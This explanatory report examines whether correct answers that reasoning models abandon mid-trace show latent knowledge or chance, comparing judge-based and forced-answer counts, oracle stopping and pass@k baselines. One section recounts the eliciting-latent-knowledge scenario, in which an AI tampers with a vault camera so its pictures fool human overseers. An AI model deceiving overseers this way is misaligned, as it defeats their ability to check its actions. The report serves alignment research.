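# Whether a correct answer that a reasoning model abandons shows knowledge or chance

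## What an abandoned correct answer is, and the two ways to explain it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. Special markers separate this working, called the *reasoning trace*, from the *final answer*, which is the part that a benchmark scores. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the trace as a search in which the model follows one path to an answer, writes something like "wait" or "alternatively", and then tries another path that may lead to a different answer.

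Any answer to the whole question that the trace names or settles on before the end is a *candidate answer*. A subtotal along the way does not count. When an earlier candidate is right but the final answer is wrong, the trace contains an *abandoned correct answer*. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, call this "answer drift". If the candidates in order are a₁, a₂, …, aₙ and the correct answer is a*, the trace shows answer drift when aₙ differs from a* and at least one earlier candidate equals a*. In *ARBOR* (2026), a study of failures in long traces, between a sixth and a third of the failing traces contained a correct solution.

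Some people take an abandoned correct answer as evidence that the model knew more than its final answer shows. Others reply that a model names many candidates during a long search, and that one of them will sometimes be right by luck.

### An invented example

Suppose someone asks a model how many different ways there are to arrange the letters of BALL. The correct answer is 12. Four distinct letters have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings, but the two Ls are identical, so each arrangement appears twice among the 24.

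In this invented case, the model's trace starts this way. The model writes 24, halves it because there are two Ls, and states that the answer is 12. It then rejects the halving, writing that exchanging the two Ls makes no visible difference only when they are side by side. Treating LL as a single block leaves three blocks to order, so it counts 6 arrangements with the Ls together. It subtracts these from the 24 orderings as duplicates and gives 18 as its final answer. The objection to halving is wrong, because exchanging the Ls in LABL also leaves the word unchanged, although they are apart.

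The candidates in this trace are 12 and 18, while 24 is a step in the calculation. Since 12 is correct and 18 is the final answer, 12 is an abandoned correct answer.

A *prefix* is the part of a trace up to a given point. A researcher can cut the trace right after the model states 12 and make the model answer at once, which gives a *forced answer*. Here the forced answer would almost certainly be 12, so the model would have been correct at that point, even though its final answer was wrong.

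### The two readings, and a case between them

On the knowledge reading, the model had the answer and failed to report it. The halving argument is complete and correct, so anyone who writes it down has solved the problem. The model's mistake, on this reading, was not stopping there. Zhang and colleagues interpret intermediate answers in general this way. They trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct. They concluded from the classifiers' success that the models have this information but fail to use it.

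Lee and colleagues built a similar view into training. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every wrong trace the same low reward. Their method gives a higher reward to a trace that reached the correct answer and then abandoned it, because such a trace "demonstrated partial capability". This bonus shrinks the longer the model continues after abandoning the answer. The method also rewards the text leading up to the correct answer, which makes sense if the model solved the problem there, but partly rewards guessing if the model reached the answer by chance.

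On the chance reading, the trace contains 12 because the model tried several answers and one of them was right. The model might have a few methods for words with repeated letters. It can halve the total, subtract some duplicates, or divide by the number of different letters (which would give 8), but it can't tell which method fits. On each attempt it tries a few of them in no particular order. When it tries halving, 12 appears in the trace, but the model has no more reason to choose 12 than 8 or 18. A correct candidate that enters a trace this way is a *chance hit*. Multiple-choice questions are the extreme case, since a trace that goes through all four options will always include the correct one, whatever the model knows.

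The chance explanation is persuasive largely because an observer needs the answer key to pick 12 out of the list as the abandoned correct answer, and the model had only the list. A LessWrong post, *fragile correctness cases of reasoning harming performance*, tracked the answers of Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, through its traces on multiple-choice questions. Its author raised this objection to the results, noting that the model might have been guessing and happened to land on the correct option.

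In a case between these two, which probably deserves more attention than either, the model leans weakly towards the right answer. Suppose it attempts the BALL question afresh 100 times, and 40 attempts end on 12, 35 on 18 and the other 25 on assorted numbers. Then 12 is the model's most common answer, and its appearance in a trace is not just chance. But any single attempt is more likely to end wrong than right, and it would be a stretch to say that the model had the answer and withheld it.

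The LessWrong post uses "fragile correctness" for a hypothesised state in which the model currently favours the correct answer but further reasoning can move it away. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) makes this idea more exact by defining two probabilities at each point in a trace. One is the chance that the answer is correct if the model stops there, and the other is the chance that the answer it eventually finishes with is correct. These can differ. In the paper's hypothetical example, two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correct, but the answer available now has a 75% chance of being correct in one and a 25% chance in the other. Stopping now would therefore raise the chance of a correct answer in the first trace and lower it in the second.

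A gap between these two numbers does not by itself show a weak lean, though. A model that has just written down 12 by luck will also tend to answer 12 if stopped there, and to abandon it if it continues. A single trace like the one about BALL looks the same whether the model knew the answer, leaned towards it or hit on it by luck.

### Three standards for knowing an answer

Part of the disagreement is about the word "know". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) collects five definitions from philosophy, works out what each would mean for a language model, and reports a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, who preferred different ones. Several of the definitions exclude lucky guesses, for different reasons. The philosopher Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief, but he doesn't count a guess as a belief, because a belief has to fit into a system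 of related beliefs. By this standard, a model that believed the BALL answer would also have to accept that TOOK has 12 arrangements. Robert Nozick, as Fierro and colleagues present him, excludes guesses because nothing justifies them.

Three working standards cover most of what people mean when they say a model knows an answer it abandoned. The simplest is reliable production, meaning the model knows an answer if it gives that answer on nearly every attempt. A model that ends on 12 in 97 of 100 attempts passes, and if it abandons 12 in one of the other three, that looks like a slip. A model that ends on 12 in only 40 of 100 attempts fails.

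Much research on language models has used a cruder standard, under which a model knows a fact if it gets the fact right once. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, object that a model's output varies with how the question is phrased and how each next word is picked, so one generated answer is weak evidence of what the model knows. They propose pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one, having the model score both, and computing the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A share of 1 is full knowledge. If the BALL model gives the correct answer, 12, a score of 0.5, against 0.6 for 18, 0.2 for 24 and 0.1 for 8, it ranks 12 correctly in two of three pairs, so it falls short of full knowledge.

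The result can depend heavily on how one extracts the scores, as Gekhman and colleagues found. They asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW has an engine called B58. The model's probability of generating "BMW" was 0.761, against 0.012 for "Volvo". But a classifier that read the model's internal activations scored both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones. For 9% of their questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The questions tested factual recall in models that do not write long traces, so the finding is weak evidence of how often reasoning models do the same. But it shows that a model can meet the ranking standard without producing the correct answer.

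The reverse also happened on some questions, where the model generated a correct answer among its 1,000 but the scoring failed to pick it out. Gekhman and colleagues say this could reflect guessing rather than knowing. This is the chance explanation, but here it concerns answers from separate attempts, while this report is about candidate answers within one trace.

By the remaining standard, justification, the model knows the answer if it has good grounds for it. The trace about BALL gives good grounds, since the halving argument is a proof. But if the model had written that BALL has four letters, three of them different, and that 4 × 3 = 12, the number would be right and the rule wrong. For HELLO, the same rule gives 5 × 4 = 20, but the correct count is 60. Epistemologists use the term epistemic luck for cases where a belief is true only by accident, and *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded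 Without Success* (2026) applies it to language models that act correctly but give a faulty explanation of why.

Whether the model in the invented example knew the answer therefore depends on the standard. It ended on 12 in 40 of 100 attempts and once wrote out the halving argument, so it passes on justification and fails on production. It also fails on ranking with the scores above, but would pass if the scores for 12 and 18 were swapped. A model that always multiplies 4 by 3 gives 12 every time, so it passes on production but fails on justification. The claim that a model knew the answer is therefore incomplete unless it names the standard. *Latent knowledge* is information that a model has by some stated test but does not give in its answer.

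### Why it matters for eliciting latent knowledge

The phrase comes from an older problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence of actions it could take, then carries out one whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some sequences would let the diamond disappear and tamper with the camera so that the pictures still look good. An AI that predicts those pictures correctly must in some sense "know" about the tampering, and the problem is how to train it to report what it knows.

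Training a model on easy questions that people can check may not be enough to make it honest, because a model that has learned to give whatever answer a person would believe after seeing the pictures performs just as well on those questions as one that reports the facts. The problem remains open. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct.

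An abandoned correct answer looks like a small, convenient example of the same thing. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the 2021 work, identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. BALL needs no such mapping, because the 12 appears in the trace in plain English and researchers can check it against the answer key. If the knowledge reading is right, they can use such traces to practise getting answers out of a model that has them. But if the chance reading is right, the model has no such knowledge to extract, and a method that seems to extract the 12 succeeds only because of the key. Nobody has a key in the vault, so a person who found both a 12 and an 18 in a trace there would not know which to trust.

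The argument about the vault also gives a reason to discount luck, which the argument about BALL does not. Christiano and colleagues infer knowledge from an accurate prediction of a complicated chain of events, which a model could hardly get right by luck. When a trace names several numbers and one of them is right, the model may still have found it by luck.

Four tests try to do that. A chance baseline estimates how often traces would contain the correct answer if their candidates were only draws from the model's guesses, and compares that rate with the observed one. In resampling, researchers keep the trace up to the correct answer, have the model continue it several times, and count how many continuations end on that answer, as Zhou and colleagues did. A derivation check looks at whether the trace argues for the correct answer or only names it; *TuringSpace* (2026), which tests models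 on interactive CAPTCHAs, credits a model with reasoning out a solution only if an observation or a computation supports it. The last test measures how confident the model was in the correct answer when it appeared, compared with its confidence in the alternatives.

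## How abandoned correct answers are detected and counted

Researchers look for abandoned correct answers in two ways. They can give the finished trace to a second language model, the *judge*, and ask whether the correct answer appears in it. Or they can cut the trace at many points and force the reasoning model to answer at each. Forcing can bring out a correct answer that the trace never states, so the two methods don't count quite the same thing.

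### Searching the text with a judge model

In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) studied quantization, which stores a model's parameters in fewer bits to save memory. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, the 500 competition problems of the benchmark MATH-500 and sorted its wrong answers into four categories. In an "overthinking" error, the model reaches the correct solution but does not commit to it. In a logical error, the model's plan goes wrong early, before it reaches any correct solution. In an arithmetic error, the plan is sound but the model makes a calculation mistake. The fourth category covers everything else, including badly formatted answers and invented constraints. The researchers labelled some of the wrong answers by hand, adjusted the instructions for GPT-5, which acted as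 judge, until it matched their labels more than 95% of the time, and then had it label the rest.

At full precision the model got 72 problems wrong, and the judge classified 19 of them (26%) as overthinking. After compression to 3 bits with a method called AWQ, the model got 265 wrong, and the judge classified 139 (52%) as overthinking. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that compressed models fail "because they cannot stop thinking". But compression also lengthened the average trace from 5,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 23,400, and a longer trace has more chances to include the right answer by luck. The judge's label doesn't distinguish those lucky answers from ones the model knew and abandoned.

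Their intervention is better evidence for their view. They lowered the probability of 50 markers of hesitation, such as "wait" and "alternatively", which reduced overthinking errors by up to 58% at 3 bits and raised accuracy. If the correct candidates had been pure luck, making the model slower to abandon candidates would have preserved wrong ones just as readily, and accuracy might not have risen. However, some of the gain may come from shorter traces being more likely to finish. The researchers describe traces in which the compressed model keeps opening new lines of reasoning and never gives a final answer.

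Those unfinished traces also complicate the count. A model that runs out of tokens while rechecking 12 has not rejected it, but its trace can fall into the same category as one that abandons 12 for 18.

A judge can also count a correct answer that was never a candidate, for instance when the model begins its trace by copying out the options of a multiple-choice question. In a trace about BALL, the model might note that the first L comes before the second in 12 of the 24 orderings, and use that number only as a step towards something else. It might also mention an answer only to dismiss it, as in "it can't be 12". Careful instructions can exclude all of these cases, but the judge still has to recognize them in traces of 20,000 tokens.

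Abandoned correct answers can also be missed. A judge can overlook one in an unusual form, and if each failure gets exactly one category, a trace that reaches 12 and then loses it through an arithmetic slip may be counted only as an arithmetic error. GPT-5's 95% agreement with the human labellers shows that it reads traces much as they did, though the researchers had adjusted the instructions to reach that figure. The agreement does not show that the reasoning model favoured the correct answers that GPT-5 and the labellers both found.

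### Cutting the trace and forcing an answer

Forcing avoids the problem of the merely listed option because it records the answer the model would give, not the numbers it has written. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, split each trace into sentences and cut it after each one. At every cut they added the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer, and recorded how the model completed it. This produces a list with one forced answer per sentence, starting with the answer the model gives with no reasoning. For the invented BALL trace, the list might run 24, 24, 12, 12, 12, 18, 18. A researcher with the answer key can then check whether a correct entry comes before a wrong final answer.

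Such lists often contain brief flips, in which the forced answer changes for at most three sentences and then changes back. Datta and colleagues found about three per trace across three sizes of the open model Qwen3, on multiple-choice and numerical questions. They recorded the most probable answer on these tasks instead of drawing one at random, so the flips come from small changes in the text before the cut, not from random sampling.

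Datta and colleagues regard the flips as local instability rather than changes of mind, and remove them by accepting a new answer only after it appears at several cuts in a row. They use this rule to find where a model settles on its answer, but it matters just as much for counting abandoned answers. If a forced answer is correct after one sentence and wrong after the next, a simple count includes it as an abandoned correct answer, but a count that uses the rule does not.

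The other weakness is that the forcing itself may create the answer. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model by cutting traces at 160 points and ending the reasoning without any phrase that demanded an answer. In 111 of the 160 cases, the model gave no final answer within the next 220 tokens and tended to go back to reasoning. In 42 of the other 49, its answer and the forced one were both right or both wrong. The phrase therefore made little difference where the model was ready to answer, but at most points the forced answer was one it would not yet have given. A correct answer at such a point could be the model's best guess from half-finished work or just a lucky guess.

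### The first correct prefix

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, base a measure on forced answers. They split a finished trace into steps at its line breaks and test the prefixes in order, starting with the empty one. After each prefix they insert the phrase "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", followed by a final-answer heading and an opened box for the model to fill. A separate small model extracts the answer, and the researchers compare it with the answer key. The shortest prefix that yields a correct answer is the *first correct prefix*.

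If the trace's final answer is also correct, they call everything after the first correct prefix verbose overthinking, meaning it was wasted but harmless. If the final answer is wrong, they call it harmful overthinking. Their *harmful rate* is the share of all questions with harmful overthinking. It is close to a rate of abandoned correct answers, except that the correct answer need not appear in the trace. The rate also includes cases where a model guesses right with no reasoning and then reasons its way to a wrong answer.

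Most of their experiments used models that reason about images. They tested five (DualMind-VLM, MM-Eureka, ThinkLite-VL, VL-Rethinker and R1-VL) on six benchmarks. Across models, the harmful rate ranged from 3.9% to 7.8% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and from 6.6% to 14.2% on MathVista, which tests mathematics with images.

They then repeated the procedure with two text-only models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. *Oracle stopping* is the score each model would get if someone with the answer key ended every trace at its first correct prefix.

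| Model and benchmark | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with the full trace | Accuracy with oracle stopping | Average steps in the full trace | Average steps with oracle stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 125.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 372.5 | 29.9 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177.1 | 30.9 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514.2 | 144.9 |

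Caldarella and colleagues do not give the number of problems behind these percentages. AIME 2025 has 30, and 58.3% of 30 is 17.5, so the figure can't come from a single pass over the exam. The researchers may have averaged several runs. Similarly, 55.8% of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, the subset that several other teams use, is not a whole number. If the table is based on 30 AIME problems, each model's harmful rate of 33.3% is about ten problems, which is compatible with an underlying rate from about 19% to 51%.

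The researchers checked how stable the first correct prefix is, using VL-Rethinker on a benchmark of visual mathematics problems. They varied the random seed, the model that extracts the answer, and the forcing phrase, and the problems' order of difficulty stayed much the same each time. Changing the phrase made the most difference. But both the original phrase and the alternative, which begins "I got it now", say that the model has found the answer. If that wording leads the model to guess, it would do so with either phrase, and the check would not reveal this.

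In the experiments with images, they also tracked forced answers after the first correct prefix. The probability that the forced answer was still correct fell quickly and levelled off at about 0.2 after roughly 100 further steps, which they take as a sign that reasoning is unstable. Some of the fall follows from the method, because the curve starts at the first moment a forced answer happened to be right. If forced answers flip as often as Datta and colleagues found, many of those correct answers will not last.

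The far end of the curve is harder still to interpret. The average trace in these experiments had about 17 steps, so one that continues for 100 steps after a correct answer is very unusual, and the model was probably struggling with the problem. Zhou and colleagues measured how much this kind of selection can matter. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, even though the traces that kept running throughout improved by 8.5 points. The average fell because the traces that finished and dropped out of it were more often correct. Zhou and colleagues did not measure survival after a first correct answer, so their correction does not transfer directly, but the same caution applies to a curve that ends in a few very long traces.

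To find out why models abandon correct answers, Caldarella and colleagues gave 4,842 harmful traces from the image experiments to a judge model. The judge compared the last prefix that gave a correct answer with the complete trace and classified the cause of the change as a visual, calculation or logical error. In one example, a model changed a correct count of 6 to 5 after wrongly observing that bricks were missing on one side. Calculation errors were not the largest category for any model on any benchmark.

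This result assumes that the correct answer had some support, because all three categories describe a mistake made after it. None covers a correct answer without support, and the judge's instructions required a choice even in ambiguous cases. A trace in which the model guessed 6 and then miscounted would get the same label as one in which it counted properly and then misread the picture.

### Why oracle stopping rewards a single hit

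The gap between 58.3% and 91.7% is the harmful rate in another form, not separate evidence that models throw away correct answers they have found. Let zᵢ be 1 if the forced answer after step i is correct and 0 otherwise, and let z_N be the value for the final answer. Ordinary accuracy is the average of z_N over all questions. Oracle stopping replaces z_N with the largest value among z₀, z₁, …, z_N, which is 1 if any of them is 1. The two scores therefore differ only on questions where the final answer is wrong and some earlier forced answer was right. These are the cases defined as harmful overthinking, so the gain from oracle stopping must equal the harmful rate. In the table it does, apart from rounding (77.9 − 55.8 = 22.1 for Qwen3 on GPQA).

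The maximum is 1 whether a trace has 300 correct forced answers in a row or one correct answer among 300 wrong ones. The procedure of Caldarella and colleagues stops at the first correct forced answer, without forcing a second one at the same point or checking whether the next prefix gives the same result. Oracle stopping thus treats the prefixes of one trace the way *pass@k* treats k separate attempts, counting a question as solved if at least one is right. An average Qwen3 trace on AIME has more than 370 steps, which gives many chances for a single correct answer.

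In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) inserted the end-of-reasoning marker at every sentence boundary in traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking and kept the best stopping point in hindsight. This oracle recovered 61% of the model's failures on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 questions each. They conclude that a substantial portion of failures come from overthinking rather than inability. In their main experiments, the same model averaged 77.1% and 76.2% on the two exams over 32 runs. If its accuracy before the oracle was applied was similar, one pass over the 60 questions would leave about 14 failures, and the oracle would recover eight or nine.

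Stopping rules that work without the answer key have done much worse. *ThinkBrake* proposes a rule that ends the reasoning when the end marker becomes almost as probable as the most likely next word. On AIME, where the oracle recovered most failures, this rule lowered the model's accuracy from 77.1% to 67.2% on the 2024 exam and from 76.2% to 62.8% on the 2025 exam. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped their image models after five identical forced answers in a row, average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Zhou and colleagues replayed 44 configurations of usable rules on their smaller model, and none raised accuracy while using fewer tokens.

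These failures don't prove that the recoverable answers were lucky, since a better rule might exist. But they do mean that an oracle score doesn't show the accuracy a model could have reached by stopping sensibly. The oracle also gains less when it has fewer places to stop. Zhou and colleagues forced an answer only every 512 tokens, which gave each trace at most eight stopping points. Their oracle gained 1.8 points on 110 traces from the smaller model and 2.5 points on 80 traces from a 7-billion-parameter one, or two traces in each case.

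### Sixteen answers at each cut

Sampling several answers from the same point in a trace reduces the influence of single hits. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut each trace into steps of roughly 256 tokens and generated 16 answers at every boundary, keeping the text before it fixed. The share of correct answers among the 16 estimates how likely the model is to answer correctly from that point. The paper calls the difference between this share at the best point in each trace and at its end "accuracy degradation".

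Six models each answered 963 questions 16 times, producing 92,448 traces. The questions came from four benchmarks: 90 from three years of AIME, 500 from MATH-500, 198 from GPQA-Diamond and 175 from LiveCodeBench, which tests programming. On average, accuracy was 9.03 percentage points lower at the end of a trace than at its best point. The drop was 1.83 points on MATH-500, 4.88 on AIME, 12.42 on LiveCodeBench and 16.98 on GPQA-Diamond.

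The AIME figure is far below what the oracle experiments suggest. Both Guan and colleagues and Song and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking, apparently in the same version. With Song and colleagues' one forced answer per sentence, recovering 61% of failures would add roughly 14 points to the model's AIME accuracy. With Guan and colleagues' 16 answers per cut, its average drop from its peak was 2.52 points. The comparison isn't exact, because Guan and colleagues included the 2026 exam and cut the traces at wider intervals. Still, it suggests that the model would not repeat many of the oracle's correct answers if asked again at the same point.

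Even 16 answers per cut do not remove the bias completely, because the best cut is still picked as the highest of several noisy measurements. Suppose a model has the same 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 20 cuts. With 16 independent answers per cut, the best cut will show about 73% correct on average just by luck, and accuracy will seem to fall by 23 points.

Guan and colleagues checked for this effect by discarding some of their recorded answers. The average drop was 11.07 points with four answers per cut, 9.87 with eight, 9.34 with twelve and 9.03 with all 16. With four, the best point also moved in nearly half the cases. The average was still falling at 16 answers, so the true average drop is probably somewhat below 9 points.

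Their method also allows the model up to 4,096 tokens to answer after each cut to its reasoning and instructs it to work step by step, so it can solve the problem afresh. This probably explains why the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 81.56% on MATH-500 with the reasoning trace removed entirely. Zhou and colleagues allowed only 48 tokens, which leaves little space for new work. A correct forced answer in the longer format therefore shows that the model can reach the right answer from that point, but not necessarily that it already had the answer.

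### Why published rates run from about 3% to about 33%

The percentages vary partly because their denominators differ. Lotfi and colleagues and the *ARBOR* study report a share of the failures, while Caldarella and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues report a share of all questions or traces. The table puts them all on the same denominator.

| Study | Method | Task | Reported count or rate | Share of all questions or traces |
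|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Forced answer every 512 tokens | MATH-500, harder levels | 10 of 367 traces | 2.7% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Judge, full-precision model | MATH-500 | 19 of 72 failures | 3.8% |
| Song and colleagues | Forced answer at every sentence | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 61% of failures | About 14% (estimated) |
| Caldarella and colleagues | Forced answer at every line break | GPQA, Qwen3 | 22.1% of questions | 22.1% |
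| Lotfi and colleagues | Judge, 3-bit model | MATH-500 | 139 of 265 failures | 27.8% |
| Caldarella and colleagues | Forced answer at every line break | AIME 2025, Qwen3 | 33.3% of questions | 33.3% |

On this basis, the judge's count for the full-precision model is close to the 3.4% forced-answer count that Zhou and colleagues got from freshly sampled traces. Both counts are for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500, so two quite different methods give roughly the same count when the model and problems are similar.

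The spacing of the cuts also affects the count. Zhou and colleagues forced answers at intervals of 1,024, 512 and 256 tokens in 240 traces, two for each of 120 problems, and found 5, 5 and 7 traces, respectively, that were correct early and wrong at the end. In the two extra traces, a correct answer appeared and vanished between two of the 512-token cuts, so only the 256-token cuts revealed it. Each finer grid includes all the cuts of the coarser one, so adding cuts can raise the count but never lower it. In their main set of 262 traces from the 7-billion-parameter model, widening the interval from 512 to 1,024 tokens reduced the count from 9 to 3.

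Two extra traces are too few to show how much the count would rise if they cut at every sentence. But finer cuts certainly raise the count, which helps explain why the teams that cut at every sentence or line break get the largest numbers.

The count also depends on how long the correct answer has to last. The smaller model's 10 traces out of 367 each had a correct forced answer in the first 2,048 tokens and a wrong final answer. When Zhou and colleagues required the same correct answer at two consecutive cuts, the count fell to 8 (2.2%), and the larger model's fell from 9 to 3 of 262. When they instead counted every trace in which a correct forced answer was ever followed by a wrong one, the smaller model's count rose to 40 (10.9%). Most of those traces returned to the correct answer by the end, so they don't count as abandoned correct answers here.

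In the tests done so far, the forcing phrase seems to matter less than the spacing. Zhou and colleagues also compared taking the most probable forced answer with drawing one at random. On the 240 traces, the count was 5 with the most probable answer and 6, 7 and 4 in three random draws. Those differences are as large as the effect of halving the spacing, and they show how few cases some of these rates are based on.

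Answer format has an effect too, since a model that wavers among four options will often pass through the right one. This fits the large drop on GPQA-Diamond and the 14.9% rate of lost answers in the LessWrong post on Gemma, both from multiple-choice questions. But format can't explain everything, because Guan and colleagues found a 12.42-point drop on LiveCodeBench, where the model has to write a working program.

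Harder problems can raise the rate at which a model abandons correct answers, but they also leave it with fewer correct answers to abandon. Zhou and colleagues found a rate of 1.5% on the easiest two of the five levels in MATH-500, 2.7% on the harder levels, and 3.8% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems on which the model's final accuracy was only 48.8%. When they gave the smaller model the 30 problems of AIME 2024, four times each, only 12 of the 120 traces had a correct forced answer early on. None of the 12 ended wrong, although with so few traces the true rate could be as high as about 25%.

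The limit on trace length has a similar effect, because a short limit can stop the model before it abandons a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues normally stopped traces at 4,096 tokens. When they raised the limit to 16,384, the share of traces that reached it fell from 44% to 11%. The rate of lost correct answers was 3.3% in the longer traces, compared with 2.5% when the same traces were cut off at 4,096 tokens.

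## How often search alone would hit the correct answer

A count of abandoned correct answers is evidence of knowledge only if it is higher than guessing would give. This applies even to the highest counts, in which a model loses a correct answer on a third of the questions, because a search can pass through correct answers by luck. To estimate what guessing would give, one can start from a measure called pass@k.

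### Pass@k

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a question is correct. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, trace it to work in 2019 and 2021 on programs written by models. It suits programs because anyone can run each attempt against tests and keep one that passes. Most mathematics questions come without such tests. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, point out that pass@k is then the score a model would get if a perfect checker chose among its attempts.

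If each attempt at a question has probability p of being right, all k attempts are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a sample. With n attempts, of which c are correct, the standard estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. For example, 8 attempts form 28 pairs. If 2 of the 8 are correct, 15 of those pairs contain only wrong answers, and the estimate of pass@2 is 13/28, or 46%.

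Putting the observed success rate c/n into the first formula is simpler but gives too low a figure on average. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering each question correctly, and a researcher samples eight attempts per question. The true pass@6 is 46.9%. Over many questions, the estimate above averages 46.9%, while the simpler calculation averages about 37%. The error shrinks as n grows, and Dang and colleagues, who use the simpler calculation, sample 100 attempts per question. In a study of abandoned answers, this error would understate how often a model reaches the correct answer by luck.

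Researchers often read pass@k as a measure of hidden ability. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, write that a model may fail a hard question once "yet still possess the latent ability to solve it given more tries". Liu and colleagues call pass@k a measure of potential and show that it can be far higher than ordinary accuracy. On a small set of Putnam competition problems, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, answered 27.3% correctly when it always chose the most probable next word. Its pass@16, the chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right, was 88.4%, and its chance of getting all 16 right was 11.7%.

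A model with very little ability could reach that 88.4%. If the problems were all equally hard, a 13% chance of success per attempt would be enough. We cannot determine from pass@k whether a 13% chance counts as latent ability or luck, and the same question is in dispute for abandoned answers.

### From pass@k to a chance baseline

Now apply the same arithmetic to one trace. Assume that the trace names k candidates, that each is independently correct with probability p, and that the last one becomes the final answer. The trace contains a correct candidate somewhere with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is pass@k. Its final answer is correct with probability p, which is pass@1. The cases where some candidate is correct but the final one is wrong are what remains:

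chance baseline = pass@k − pass@1 = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.1 and k = 6, the final answer is right 10% of the time and pass@6 is 46.9%. The model therefore abandons a correct answer on 36.9% of questions, even though it has no information about which candidate is correct. A correct answer appears in 41% of its failures. The table gives the baseline for other values.

| Chance that each candidate is correct | 2 candidates | 3 candidates | 6 candidates | 10 candidates |
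|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0% | 17.1% | 36.9% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 21.0% | 35.7% | 58.2% | 67.2% |
| 60% | 24.0% | 33.6% | 39.6% | 40.0% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The baseline is low for a very weak guesser, because it seldom hits the correct answer, and for a very strong one, because it seldom ends on a wrong answer. For guessers in between, a handful of candidates is enough to match the highest published rates.

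Search alone can also reproduce the increase that Lotfi and colleagues found when compression lengthened a model's traces, where the share of failures containing an abandoned correct answer doubled from 26% to 52%. If each candidate had a 10% chance of being right, a guesser naming four candidates per trace would have abandoned a correct one in 27% of its failures, and a guesser naming eight would have done so in 52%. The 10% is invented, and the compressed model may well have lost answers it knew, but doubling the number of guesses would have the same effect on the count.

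A model that can recognise correct answers will abandon fewer of them, so a rate below the baseline doesn't mean that the correct answers were lucky. If the guesser with p = 0.1 and six candidates could recognise correct answers perfectly, it would still hit the answer on 46.9% of questions but would never abandon it. It is therefore more informative to compare how often traces contain a correct answer, whether kept or abandoned, with how often guessing would produce one.

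### Uneven questions, repeated guesses and eliminated options

The formula needs a value of p for each question, and using the average over a benchmark gives the wrong result. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per candidate on half the questions and no chance on the rest. Its average is 10%, as before. Six candidates would hit the answer on 73.8% of the questions in the first half and none in the second, so pass@6 is 36.9% overall and the baseline is 26.9%. Using only the average would give a baseline of 36.9%, which attributes ten points too much to luck. (This baseline matches the pass@6 figure only by coincidence.)

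The error always goes in this direction, because each extra guess adds less than the one before. Extra guesses add little on questions the model nearly always gets right and nothing on questions it can't get right. In the extreme case, a model that always solves a tenth of the questions and never solves the others has an average of 10% and a baseline of zero.

Real models are uneven in this way, and training can make them more so. Dang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on worked solutions to school mathematics problems and tracked its success rate on each test question. As training went on, pass@1 (the chance that a single attempt is correct) kept rising, while pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) began to fall for larger k. The model's errors had become concentrated in fewer questions, which it failed repeatedly. So two models with the same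 accuracy can have quite different baselines for how often search alone would hit the correct answer.

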